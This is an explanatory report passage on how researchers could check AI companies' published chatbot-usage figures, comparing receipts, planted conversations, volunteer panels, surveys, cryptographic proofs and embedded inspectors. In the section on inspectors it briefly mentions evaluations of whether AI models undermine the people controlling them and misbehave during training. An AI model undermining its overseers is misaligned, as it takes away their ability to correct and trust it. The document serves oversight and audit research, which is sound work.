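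If a company drops a share d of its conversations at random, the chance that n independent checks all miss the gap is (1 − d)ⁿ. With 1% of conversations missing and 300 checks, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the company instead drops whole accounts, all the conversations from one person count as only one independent check, so checking 300 conversations from 30 people would miss the loss of 1% of accounts 74% of the time.

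A company with something to hide would choose which records to delete. The table covers a case in which the company removes 100 of the 375 conversations that show suicidal intent from the earlier sample of 250,000.

| What the company drops | Conversations that users check | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all conversations, at random | Any | About 300 |
| 100 of the 375 suicidal conversations | A random selection of all conversations | About 7,500 |
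| 100 of the 375 suicidal conversations | Only suicidal conversations | 10 |
| 100 of the 375 suicidal conversations | Only ordinary conversations | No number is enough |

If a company deleted only conversations with people in crisis, a thousand volunteers who checked receipts for their recipes and homework would find nothing wrong. Ten receipts from people in crisis would probably expose the deletion, but those people may not think to check, or may not want a researcher to know. An app that checked every receipt automatically could report a missing conversation without sending its text. The app would have to request the hashes anonymously, because a company that knew which users were checking could keep their conversations and delete other people's.

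A receipt proves only that a conversation is in the committed logs. The company could still leave people out afterwards, as Facebook did, so the test has to cover the records the query used. Receipts also can't reveal fake conversations the company has added.

### Planted conversations

If a company offers no receipts, researchers could have conversations with the model about a topic nobody else would mention, such as an invented breed of goat, and then ask how many conversations are about it. An answer of zero would suggest that the company had left some records out. But the rules that protect users' privacy make this test difficult.

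Sampling is one obstacle. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* used 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai. If 100 million conversations had been eligible during the study period, each would have had about a 1-in-400 chance of selection. Of 1,000 planted conversations, an average of 2.5 would have been selected, with an 8% chance that none were.

Minimum group sizes greatly increase the number of conversations researchers would have to plant. If the tool hid any group of fewer than 100 conversations, they would have to plant about 47,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing their group in the results. They would also need many accounts, because Anthropic's tool also sets a minimum number of accounts per group.

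Anthropic also reveals the dates a sample covers only after the study. An auditor who didn't know in advance which two months the sample would cover would have to plant conversations at the same rate all year, about 280,000 in total.

Anthropic has good reason for these rules, since the attack in *CLIOPATRA* also begins with planted conversations. But the company could make an exception for an auditor without exposing anyone else. It could commit to the list of sampled conversations before the auditor named its accounts, then prove which of the auditor's own conversations were on the list. The minimum group size would no longer matter. If the auditor planted about 1,200 conversations within the study period, an honest sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

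The subject of the planted conversations matters as much as their number. Planted conversations about goats would not reveal that a company had deleted only conversations about suicide. Fake conversations about suicide would be a better test, but they might set off the company's emergency measures, break its terms of use and distort the statistic the auditor wants to check.

### A company that recognises the auditor

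Planted conversations work only if the company can't tell them from real ones. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to pollute less when they recognised an official emissions test. Engineers at West Virginia University had helped expose the cheating by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

Researchers have studied a similar problem in audits of AI models, where a company can give an auditor better answers than it gives its customers. Godinot and colleagues proved in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) that if a company's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions measures properties such as fairness between groups better than choosing them at random. The theorem is about models, not logs, but the same worry applies to an auditor who relies on a few carefully designed conversations,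 because a company can learn to treat those conversations differently.

Auditors' test conversations may not be hard to spot. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven public collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. It did best on conversations by paid workers following instructions, recognising 86% of them. Some of those workers were told to provoke harmful replies, so a careful auditor should be harder to spot. Still, it would be safer to recruit people who already use the chatbot and check the conversations they would have had anyway.

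### The AI Observatory

Outsiders can also compare a company's figures with conversations collected elsewhere, without the company's help. The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions, published such a collection in 2026. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that it combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets. They come from 5,000 people who used 52 models between 2023 and 2025 and agreed to share their conversations. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo that no independent source existed to corroborate the companies' own reports.

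The team applied Anthropic's filter for selecting work-related conversations. It removed 48% of the data, and the removed conversations differed in content from the rest. The filter is reasonable for a study of jobs, but readers who take the results to describe all use could be badly misled.

Some of Anthropic's research covers more than work. In a report on its economic index, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations as personal, educational or work-related. The Observatory's result is therefore evidence that a filter can change the findings, but not that Anthropic hid the other half.

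The Observatory is also too small to check rare events precisely. At a rate of 0.15%, it would contain about 37 relevant conversations, which gives a margin of error of about ±32%. The true margin would be wider because many conversations come from the same people.

### Who is in WildChat

WildChat, the public collection that several of the studies above used to test their classifiers, shows how unusual an outside sample can be. Its makers offered free access to ChatGPT on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, to people who agreed to let them record and publish their conversations. Users didn't need an account. The Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, warns that the service mainly attracted developers and others connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have affected what they wrote.

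Yet programming does not dominate the collection. *What do people really ask chatbots?* (Willison, 2024) reports that the Washington Post sorted 458 of the conversations and found that 7% were about coding, 18% were homework help and 21% were creative writing and roleplay. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports some form of fiction in more than a third of the English conversations in the first release. Heavy users wrote much of it, including one who returned to the same story about a news editor named Meredith Lexington in more than 30 conversations.

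Sexual content is also much more common in WildChat than in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people chose to share. OpenAI's moderation software flagged it at a rate of 5.93% in WildChat and 0.08% in ShareGPT, according to *WildChat* (2024). The software flagged self-harm in WildChat at a rate of 0.05%. OpenAI's post gave the same figure for the share of messages showing suicidal intent, but the match does little to confirm it because the two classifiers looked for different things and some of the flagged text is probably fiction.

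WildChat is also missing records. Suh and Chang note that the larger release began with about 4.8 million conversations but contains about 3.2 million after its makers filtered out toxic ones. A researcher who used it to check whether another dataset left out conversations about violence or abuse would be comparing one incomplete collection with another.

Adjusting for subject matter doesn't remove the differences between collections. Suh and Chang selected subsets of WildChat and two other collections with the same mix of topics, tasks and conversation lengths. A classifier could still tell any two apart 75–83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a company's figures differ from WildChat's after this kind of adjustment, the difference could come from who chose to use each service.

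### Volunteers who share their histories

Larger panels of ordinary users allow a better comparison. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a panel of 73,852 volunteers in the United States. The published figures cover the 65,689 adults whose conversations the team analysed. If all of these adults used ChatGPT in a given week, OpenAI's 0.15% would amount to about 99 of them, with a margin of error of roughly ±20%. That is precise enough to reveal a large discrepancy. But people in distress may be less willing to join a panel, and OpenAI's figure covers users in every country, not just the United States.

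Even so, a discrepancy could have an innocent explanation. The Rutgers team classified 22% of conversations as being about health and a fifth of those as emotional support, which was therefore about 4.4% of all conversations. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection. One figure counts conversations and the other counts messages, the categories are different, and OpenAI's data end about when the panel's begin. These differences could explain the gap even if OpenAI's study did not miss more than half of such use.

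Independent sources can disagree just as much with each other. Rutgers University found that 7.8% of conversations involved politics, government or law. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations from WildChat and two other public collections. No company could have hidden anything from either study, so a twofold gap between a company's figure and an outside one is weak evidence of dishonesty.

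Patterns over time may be easier to compare than overall levels. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) found that requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m. In the Rutgers panel, health questions made up their largest share of conversations at around 5 and 6 a.m. The subjects and chatbots differ, but the similarity suggests that both sources captured a real pattern among people awake before dawn. If a company had deleted all its night-time conversations, its data would not show such a peak.

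People who choose which conversations to donate to researchers can also leave out the most embarrassing ones, much as a company could. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, started with 553 transcripts that people had picked out to donate, and kept 145 after removing short conversations and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity. Complete exports avoid the problem of donors leaving conversations out, but the sample still depends on who volunteers.

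### Surveys of workers and households

Surveys can reach people who don't use AI and so don't appear in a company's logs. In a US Census Bureau survey from June 2025, 20.9% of adults reported that someone in their household had used AI as an assistant for work in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). This figure can't directly confirm a company's estimate of the share of messages about work. A household that sends two work messages and 98 others counts fully towards the survey's figure, but only 2% of its messages are about work.

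Platform data can also give a misleading picture of the workforce even when no records are missing. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared Claude conversations with US employment. Computing and mathematical jobs accounted for 32% of consumer conversations and 52% of business conversations, but only 3.4% of employment. Food preparation jobs made up 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations, probably because these workers rarely use Claude at work rather than because Anthropic deleted their conversations.

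The choice of product can reverse a conclusion. Yin and Ogut estimated how employment had changed in jobs more exposed to AI. When they switched from Claude's consumer data to its business data and kept the rest of the method the same, the estimated effect changed sign. They note that worker surveys cover a better-defined population, but that each round is often too small to give reliable figures for individual occupations.

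Company figures and the surveys they are checked against also need to cover the same period, because habits are changing quickly. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. A company's spring figures could therefore disagree with an autumn survey even if both were accurate.

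Researchers can use browsing records to roughly check a company's total number of users. Pew Research Center (2025) obtained a list of every web page that panel members visited in a browser on tracked devices in March 2025, about 2.5 million visits. Such records can show how many people opened a chatbot's website, but they miss people who use only its phone app and don't show what anyone typed.

### Comparing the same conversations

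Researchers could rule out most innocent explanations for a discrepancy by comparing their own copies of conversations with the company's logs of the same conversations. A panel like the one at Rutgers already holds copies of its members' ChatGPT conversations. With the members' consent, researchers could ask OpenAI how many conversations its logs contain for those accounts in a given month, and how many its classifier flags for suicidal intent. The people, product and period would be the same, so if the panel held 300,000 conversations and OpenAI's logs held only 290,000, the company would have to account for the other 10,000.

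Some of the missing conversations might be ones that users deleted after sharing them, which the researchers could confirm with those users. OpenAI would also have to commit to its logs before it learned who was on the panel, since it could otherwise keep complete records only for the panel's members. Even then, the check would work only for the kinds of conversation that the volunteers were willing to share.

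## How the four methods compare against a selective or dishonest company

Matching volunteers' conversations against a company's logs can reveal missing records, but a company can mislead researchers in other ways, and each method of querying its data deals with different ones. In the table, "prevented" means that the company can't use the tactic within the study, "detectable" means that a researcher who looks for it could find it, and "untouched" means that the method makes no difference. Secure enclaves have two columns because research environments and hardware enclaves work differently. Every entry assumes that the company supplies the records and that the method works as intended.

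| Company's move | Differential privacy | Secure research environment | Hardware enclave | Submitted code | Query on behalf | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or invent records before the study | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Change records between two queries | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Detectable |
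| Narrow the population without saying so | Untouched | Detectable | Untouched | Detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
| Use a convenient classifier | Untouched | Prevented | Untouched | Prevented | Prevented | Detectable |
| Report a different answer | Untouched | Detectable | Detectable | Untouched | Untouched | Detectable |
| Change the product, refuse questions or block publication | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |

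Using a convenient classifier is the only move that any of the methods prevents, and only where researchers write the definition themselves. The entry for query on behalf is the most doubtful of the three. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside teams wrote the questions, but Anthropic's staff helped adapt them and Claude supplied the labels. A cryptographic proof exposes a company that swaps the agreed classifier for another, but a company that chose the classifier itself can produce a valid proof for a convenient one. A hardware enclave could offer the same protection if its access policy named the prompt, which the policy in Google's Recorder system does not.

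Calling a narrowed population "detectable" overstates how easily researchers can notice it. A researcher can break the results down by age or language and see that a group is absent, but only if they think of the right breakdown and the data include it. Researchers using Facebook's data had a column for political leaning and still took about two years to learn that half of US users were missing. A proof helps only if the company commits to its logs before filtering them.

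In a research environment, researchers see their results before output checking, so they would notice if the company released a different number. A hardware enclave lets them detect such a change only if its attestation includes the result, as in the Cambridge design, and the company can't access the machine. When researchers submit code or the company runs a query on their behalf, they see only what the company sends them.

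None of the methods in the table stops a company from deleting records early, though Google's encrypted uploads make it harder. The last row depends more on rules than on technology. Article 40 limits refusals, a contract can protect publication, and a public log like OpenSAFELY's would show that a study had started but was never published. Researchers using any of the methods also need a dated list of product changes.

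### One claim through each method

Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's users show a given sign of distress. A company looks for them with a classifier that catches 90% of the people who show the sign (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.5% of those who don't (its specificity). Out of a million users, 1,500 show the sign, and the classifier catches 1,350 of them. It also wrongly flags about 4,990 of the other 998,500. The company would report about 6,340 users, or 0.63%, and only about one flag in five would be right.

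Privacy noise is trivial compared with classifier error. In a sample of 250,000 users, the classifier would turn a true count of 375 into about 1,586, an error of 1,211. Differential privacy at ε = 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4. A company that published its privacy budget but not its classifier's error rates would be disclosing only the much smaller source of error.

A specificity of 99.5% is also hard to achieve. McBain and colleagues measured 95% for their mental health classifier, which means ten times as many false alarms. Estimating a rate per user accurately is even harder if the classifier is applied to each conversation separately, because each one is another chance for a mistake. At 99.5% specificity per conversation, and assuming independent mistakes, about 9.5% of users with 20 conversations a week would receive at least one false flag that week.

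Researchers who know the error rates can correct the figure:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With a flagged rate of 0.634%, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected rate is 0.15%. But when a sign is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the result a lot. If the researchers believed the false-alarm rate was 0.4%, they would get 0.26%, and at 0.6% they would get 0.04%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would require reading about 76,000 conversations from people who don't show the sign.

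Reading the flagged conversations takes much less work. If a reviewer checked 400 flagged users chosen at random, about 85 would be genuine cases, and the reviewer could estimate that the classifier had correctly flagged between 0.11% and 0.16% of all users. This doesn't measure the cases the classifier missed, which are only about one in 6,600 of the users it cleared. But it would quickly expose a figure four times too high, as long as someone outside the company is allowed to read the conversations.

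| Arrangement | Who chooses the classifier | Who can test it on the real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The company | The company |
| Secure research environment | The researcher | The researcher, unless it is a clean room |
| Hardware enclave | Whoever writes the prompt, which is the company in Recorder's case | Nobody, if the conversations stay sealed |
| Submitted code | The researcher | The company |
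| Query on behalf | The researcher writes the question, and the company supplies the model | The company |
| Cryptographic proof | Whoever the two sides agree on | The company, or an auditor it allows to read them |

With differential privacy alone, the company would publish a figure very close to 0.63%, and outsiders would know the size of the noise but have no reason to suspect the classifier. A cryptographic proof would also confirm 0.63%, because the company did run that classifier on those records. A Recorder-style enclave could attest to the same figure, and nobody could read the transcripts to find out that most of the flags were wrong.

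Researchers who submit code or questions could test their classifier on WildChat first. That would catch large errors, but Anthropic's outside teams found that some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's real conversations. A classifier that reached 99.5% on one collection could easily reach only 99% on another, which would roughly double the false alarms. The researchers could detect this drop themselves only in a research environment that let them read the conversations.

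### Three kinds of data holder

How much checking is enough depends on what the company is likely to do. A company may be honest but mistaken, as the evidence suggests Facebook was when it left out half of its US users. Such a company will answer questions and correct errors, so researchers mainly need a chance to analyze the data in a different way. Either a research environment or submitted code with good documentation is adequate, if the company also reports its classifier's error rates and the researchers have an outside source for comparison. Cryptography would add little, because a company can produce a valid proof of a mistaken calculation too.

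A selective company makes no false statements but chooses the population, definition or period that suits it. Outsiders studying such a company should write the definition themselves and register it before anyone sees a result. They also need a full list of the records the company excluded, a public log of every run and a right to publish. Under those conditions, a query on behalf can be adequate, because a selective company won't alter the count. The company may still try ten definitions for its own announcements outside the study.

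A company willing to falsify records or answers could defeat all of these measures. To study such a company, researchers need a commitment to the logs made before the company knows their questions, a sample they choose themselves, and either a proof of the calculation or a neutral host to run it. They also need records from users to compare with the logs, and someone with the power to punish false answers. Even these safeguards would not reliably catch a company that deleted conversations about suicide on the day they happened, unless enough of the people affected had kept receipts or joined a panel.

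Outsiders rarely know which kind of company they are dealing with, as Facebook's researchers found, so it is safer to base the amount of checking on what the company would gain from a wrong figure. A user count that determines whether a strict law applies, such as Roblox's 46.6 million in the EU, needs much more checking than the share of chatbot messages about cooking.

### Inspectors inside the company

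An inspector working inside the company could see things that none of the four methods reveal, such as a filter that an engineer applied last year or nine definitions that its researchers tried and dropped. Anthropic and OpenAI both began admitting such inspectors in autumn 2026, though to examine the safety of their models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". Anthropic wrote that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it would let evaluators see the information and report their reasoned conclusions. The six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні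 співробітників*. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's job is to assess Anthropic's models, safety practices and handling of risk, not how customers use Claude, and Anthropic may redact customer data. The team may have tools that could reach the logs, but a right to see them for risk assessment would not make checking published usage figures part of its job. METR did study the use of Claude Code in Anthropic's separate pilot, but it received counts and descriptions, not individual messages.

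OpenAI's programme is further from usage data, and none of its first assessments would test the 0.15% figure. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The company says the first assessments concentrate on models "during training and internal use", as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the people controlling them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

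The terms still matter, because a company would probably offer similar ones to inspectors of usage data. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff before the six-week pilot starts, and it decides on each request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI declined. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

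An inspector of usage data would need to talk freely to engineers, since they know which records a filter removed. This may be difficult at OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

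Inspectors can also learn much that they can't pass on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed this and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

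Readers therefore have to trust the inspector instead of the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the arrangement began that METR did not deserve that trust. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also thought METR had too few people and pointed out that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't end its examiners' access. METR's open statement that Anthropic had removed most of its key evidence counts in favour of its independence.

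METR's published estimate also shows how an inspector can deal with selective choices. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measurement had scores on one index rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, and METR reported that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. An inspector could likewise calculate a figure on distress under several definitions and publish the range. These numbers would reveal little about how the company builds its models, so the company would have less reason to redact them.

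### Combining the methods

No single method addresses every way a company could be selective or dishonest, but several parts of the methods can be combined. The table shows one design for checking a rate of 0.15% in a sample of 250,000 conversations.

| Part | Who must run it | Rough cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily commitment to unfiltered logs | The company, with the root in an independent public log | 32 gigabytes of hashes a day for a billion conversations | Later changes to records |
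| Random sample from the committed list | The researcher | Very little | Conversations picked to suit the company |
| Registered definition and public log of runs | An intermediary or regulator | Staff time | Convenient definitions and buried studies |
| Classification of the sample | The company | About $122 with Anthropic's tool at 2024 prices | Nothing by itself |
| Proofs for 7,500 random labels | The company makes them, and a confidential auditor checks them | About $480 | False labels |
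| Reading 400 flagged conversations | An independent reviewer | About 33 hours at five minutes each | Classifier mistakes |
| Matching volunteers' histories with the logs | A research panel, with its members' consent | Recruiting and running the panel | Missing records |

The computing would cost less than $1,000, apart from the daily commitments. The company would have to classify the whole sample with a model that suits the proof system. The fastest current proofs reveal private text, so the auditor would need permission to read it. An inspector inside the company could do the auditor's and reviewer's work and also check that the commitment covers everything the chatbot receives.

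A company that only needs protection from its own mistakes could skip the commitments and proofs and pay for the reviewer and the panel. Against a selective company, the registered definition and the public log matter most. The full design makes sense only when falsification is a serious possibility, and it still needs a regulator or court to enforce it, because a company that fails a check could otherwise end the study and offer an excuse.

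Some protections also conflict. Sealing conversations in a hardware enclave prevents the company's staff from reading them, but also prevents the reviewer from doing so. Keeping questions secret makes it harder for a company to prepare its data, but also harder for its staff to check for privacy risks. Noise protects users, but a dishonest company can use it as an excuse for small changes. The joint coin toss removes that excuse but makes counts of small groups much less accurate.

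### The companies' objections

Companies object most often on privacy grounds. OpenAI's arguments in the New York Times case and the leaks of UK Biobank's data justify keeping the conversations where they are and limiting who reads them. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold a classifier's error rates, a list of excluded accounts or a daily hash, since none of these contains anyone's messages. The reviewer would read some conversations, but only a few hundred, and under the same confidentiality rules as the company's staff.

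The second objection is about trade secrets. Rivals could use conversation logs to train competing models, as the Berkeley researchers did with conversations that users had shared. White defended the redactions in METR's report by arguing that the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. That argument is much stronger for the evidence METR saw about how Anthropic develops its models than for the share of users in distress. A company that has already published such a share can hardly claim that its denominator is a secret. It may have a better case for hiding the classifier's exact instructions, if they would help people get around its safeguards, but it could show them to an auditor and still publish the error rates.

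In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) questions replacing public evidence with an evaluator's judgement. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, and that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify or falsify. Usage claims are easier to verify, because a company can state the population, period, classifier and denominator exactly, and an auditor can then say whether the count is right. Confidential inspection is therefore easier to justify for reading the conversations than for interpreting the count, which outsiders can do themselves once they have the definition and the error rates.

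Of the objections, cost best fits the companies' experience so far. Anthropic found its pilot slow and resource-intensive, mostly because of the human work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Checking a single usage figure should take far less work, and a company could reuse the commitments, sampling tools and reviewer's instructions every quarter. The fixed costs could still be excessive for a small company. The Digital Services Act deals with a similar problem by placing its heaviest duties on the largest services, and a rule on verified usage figures could do the same.
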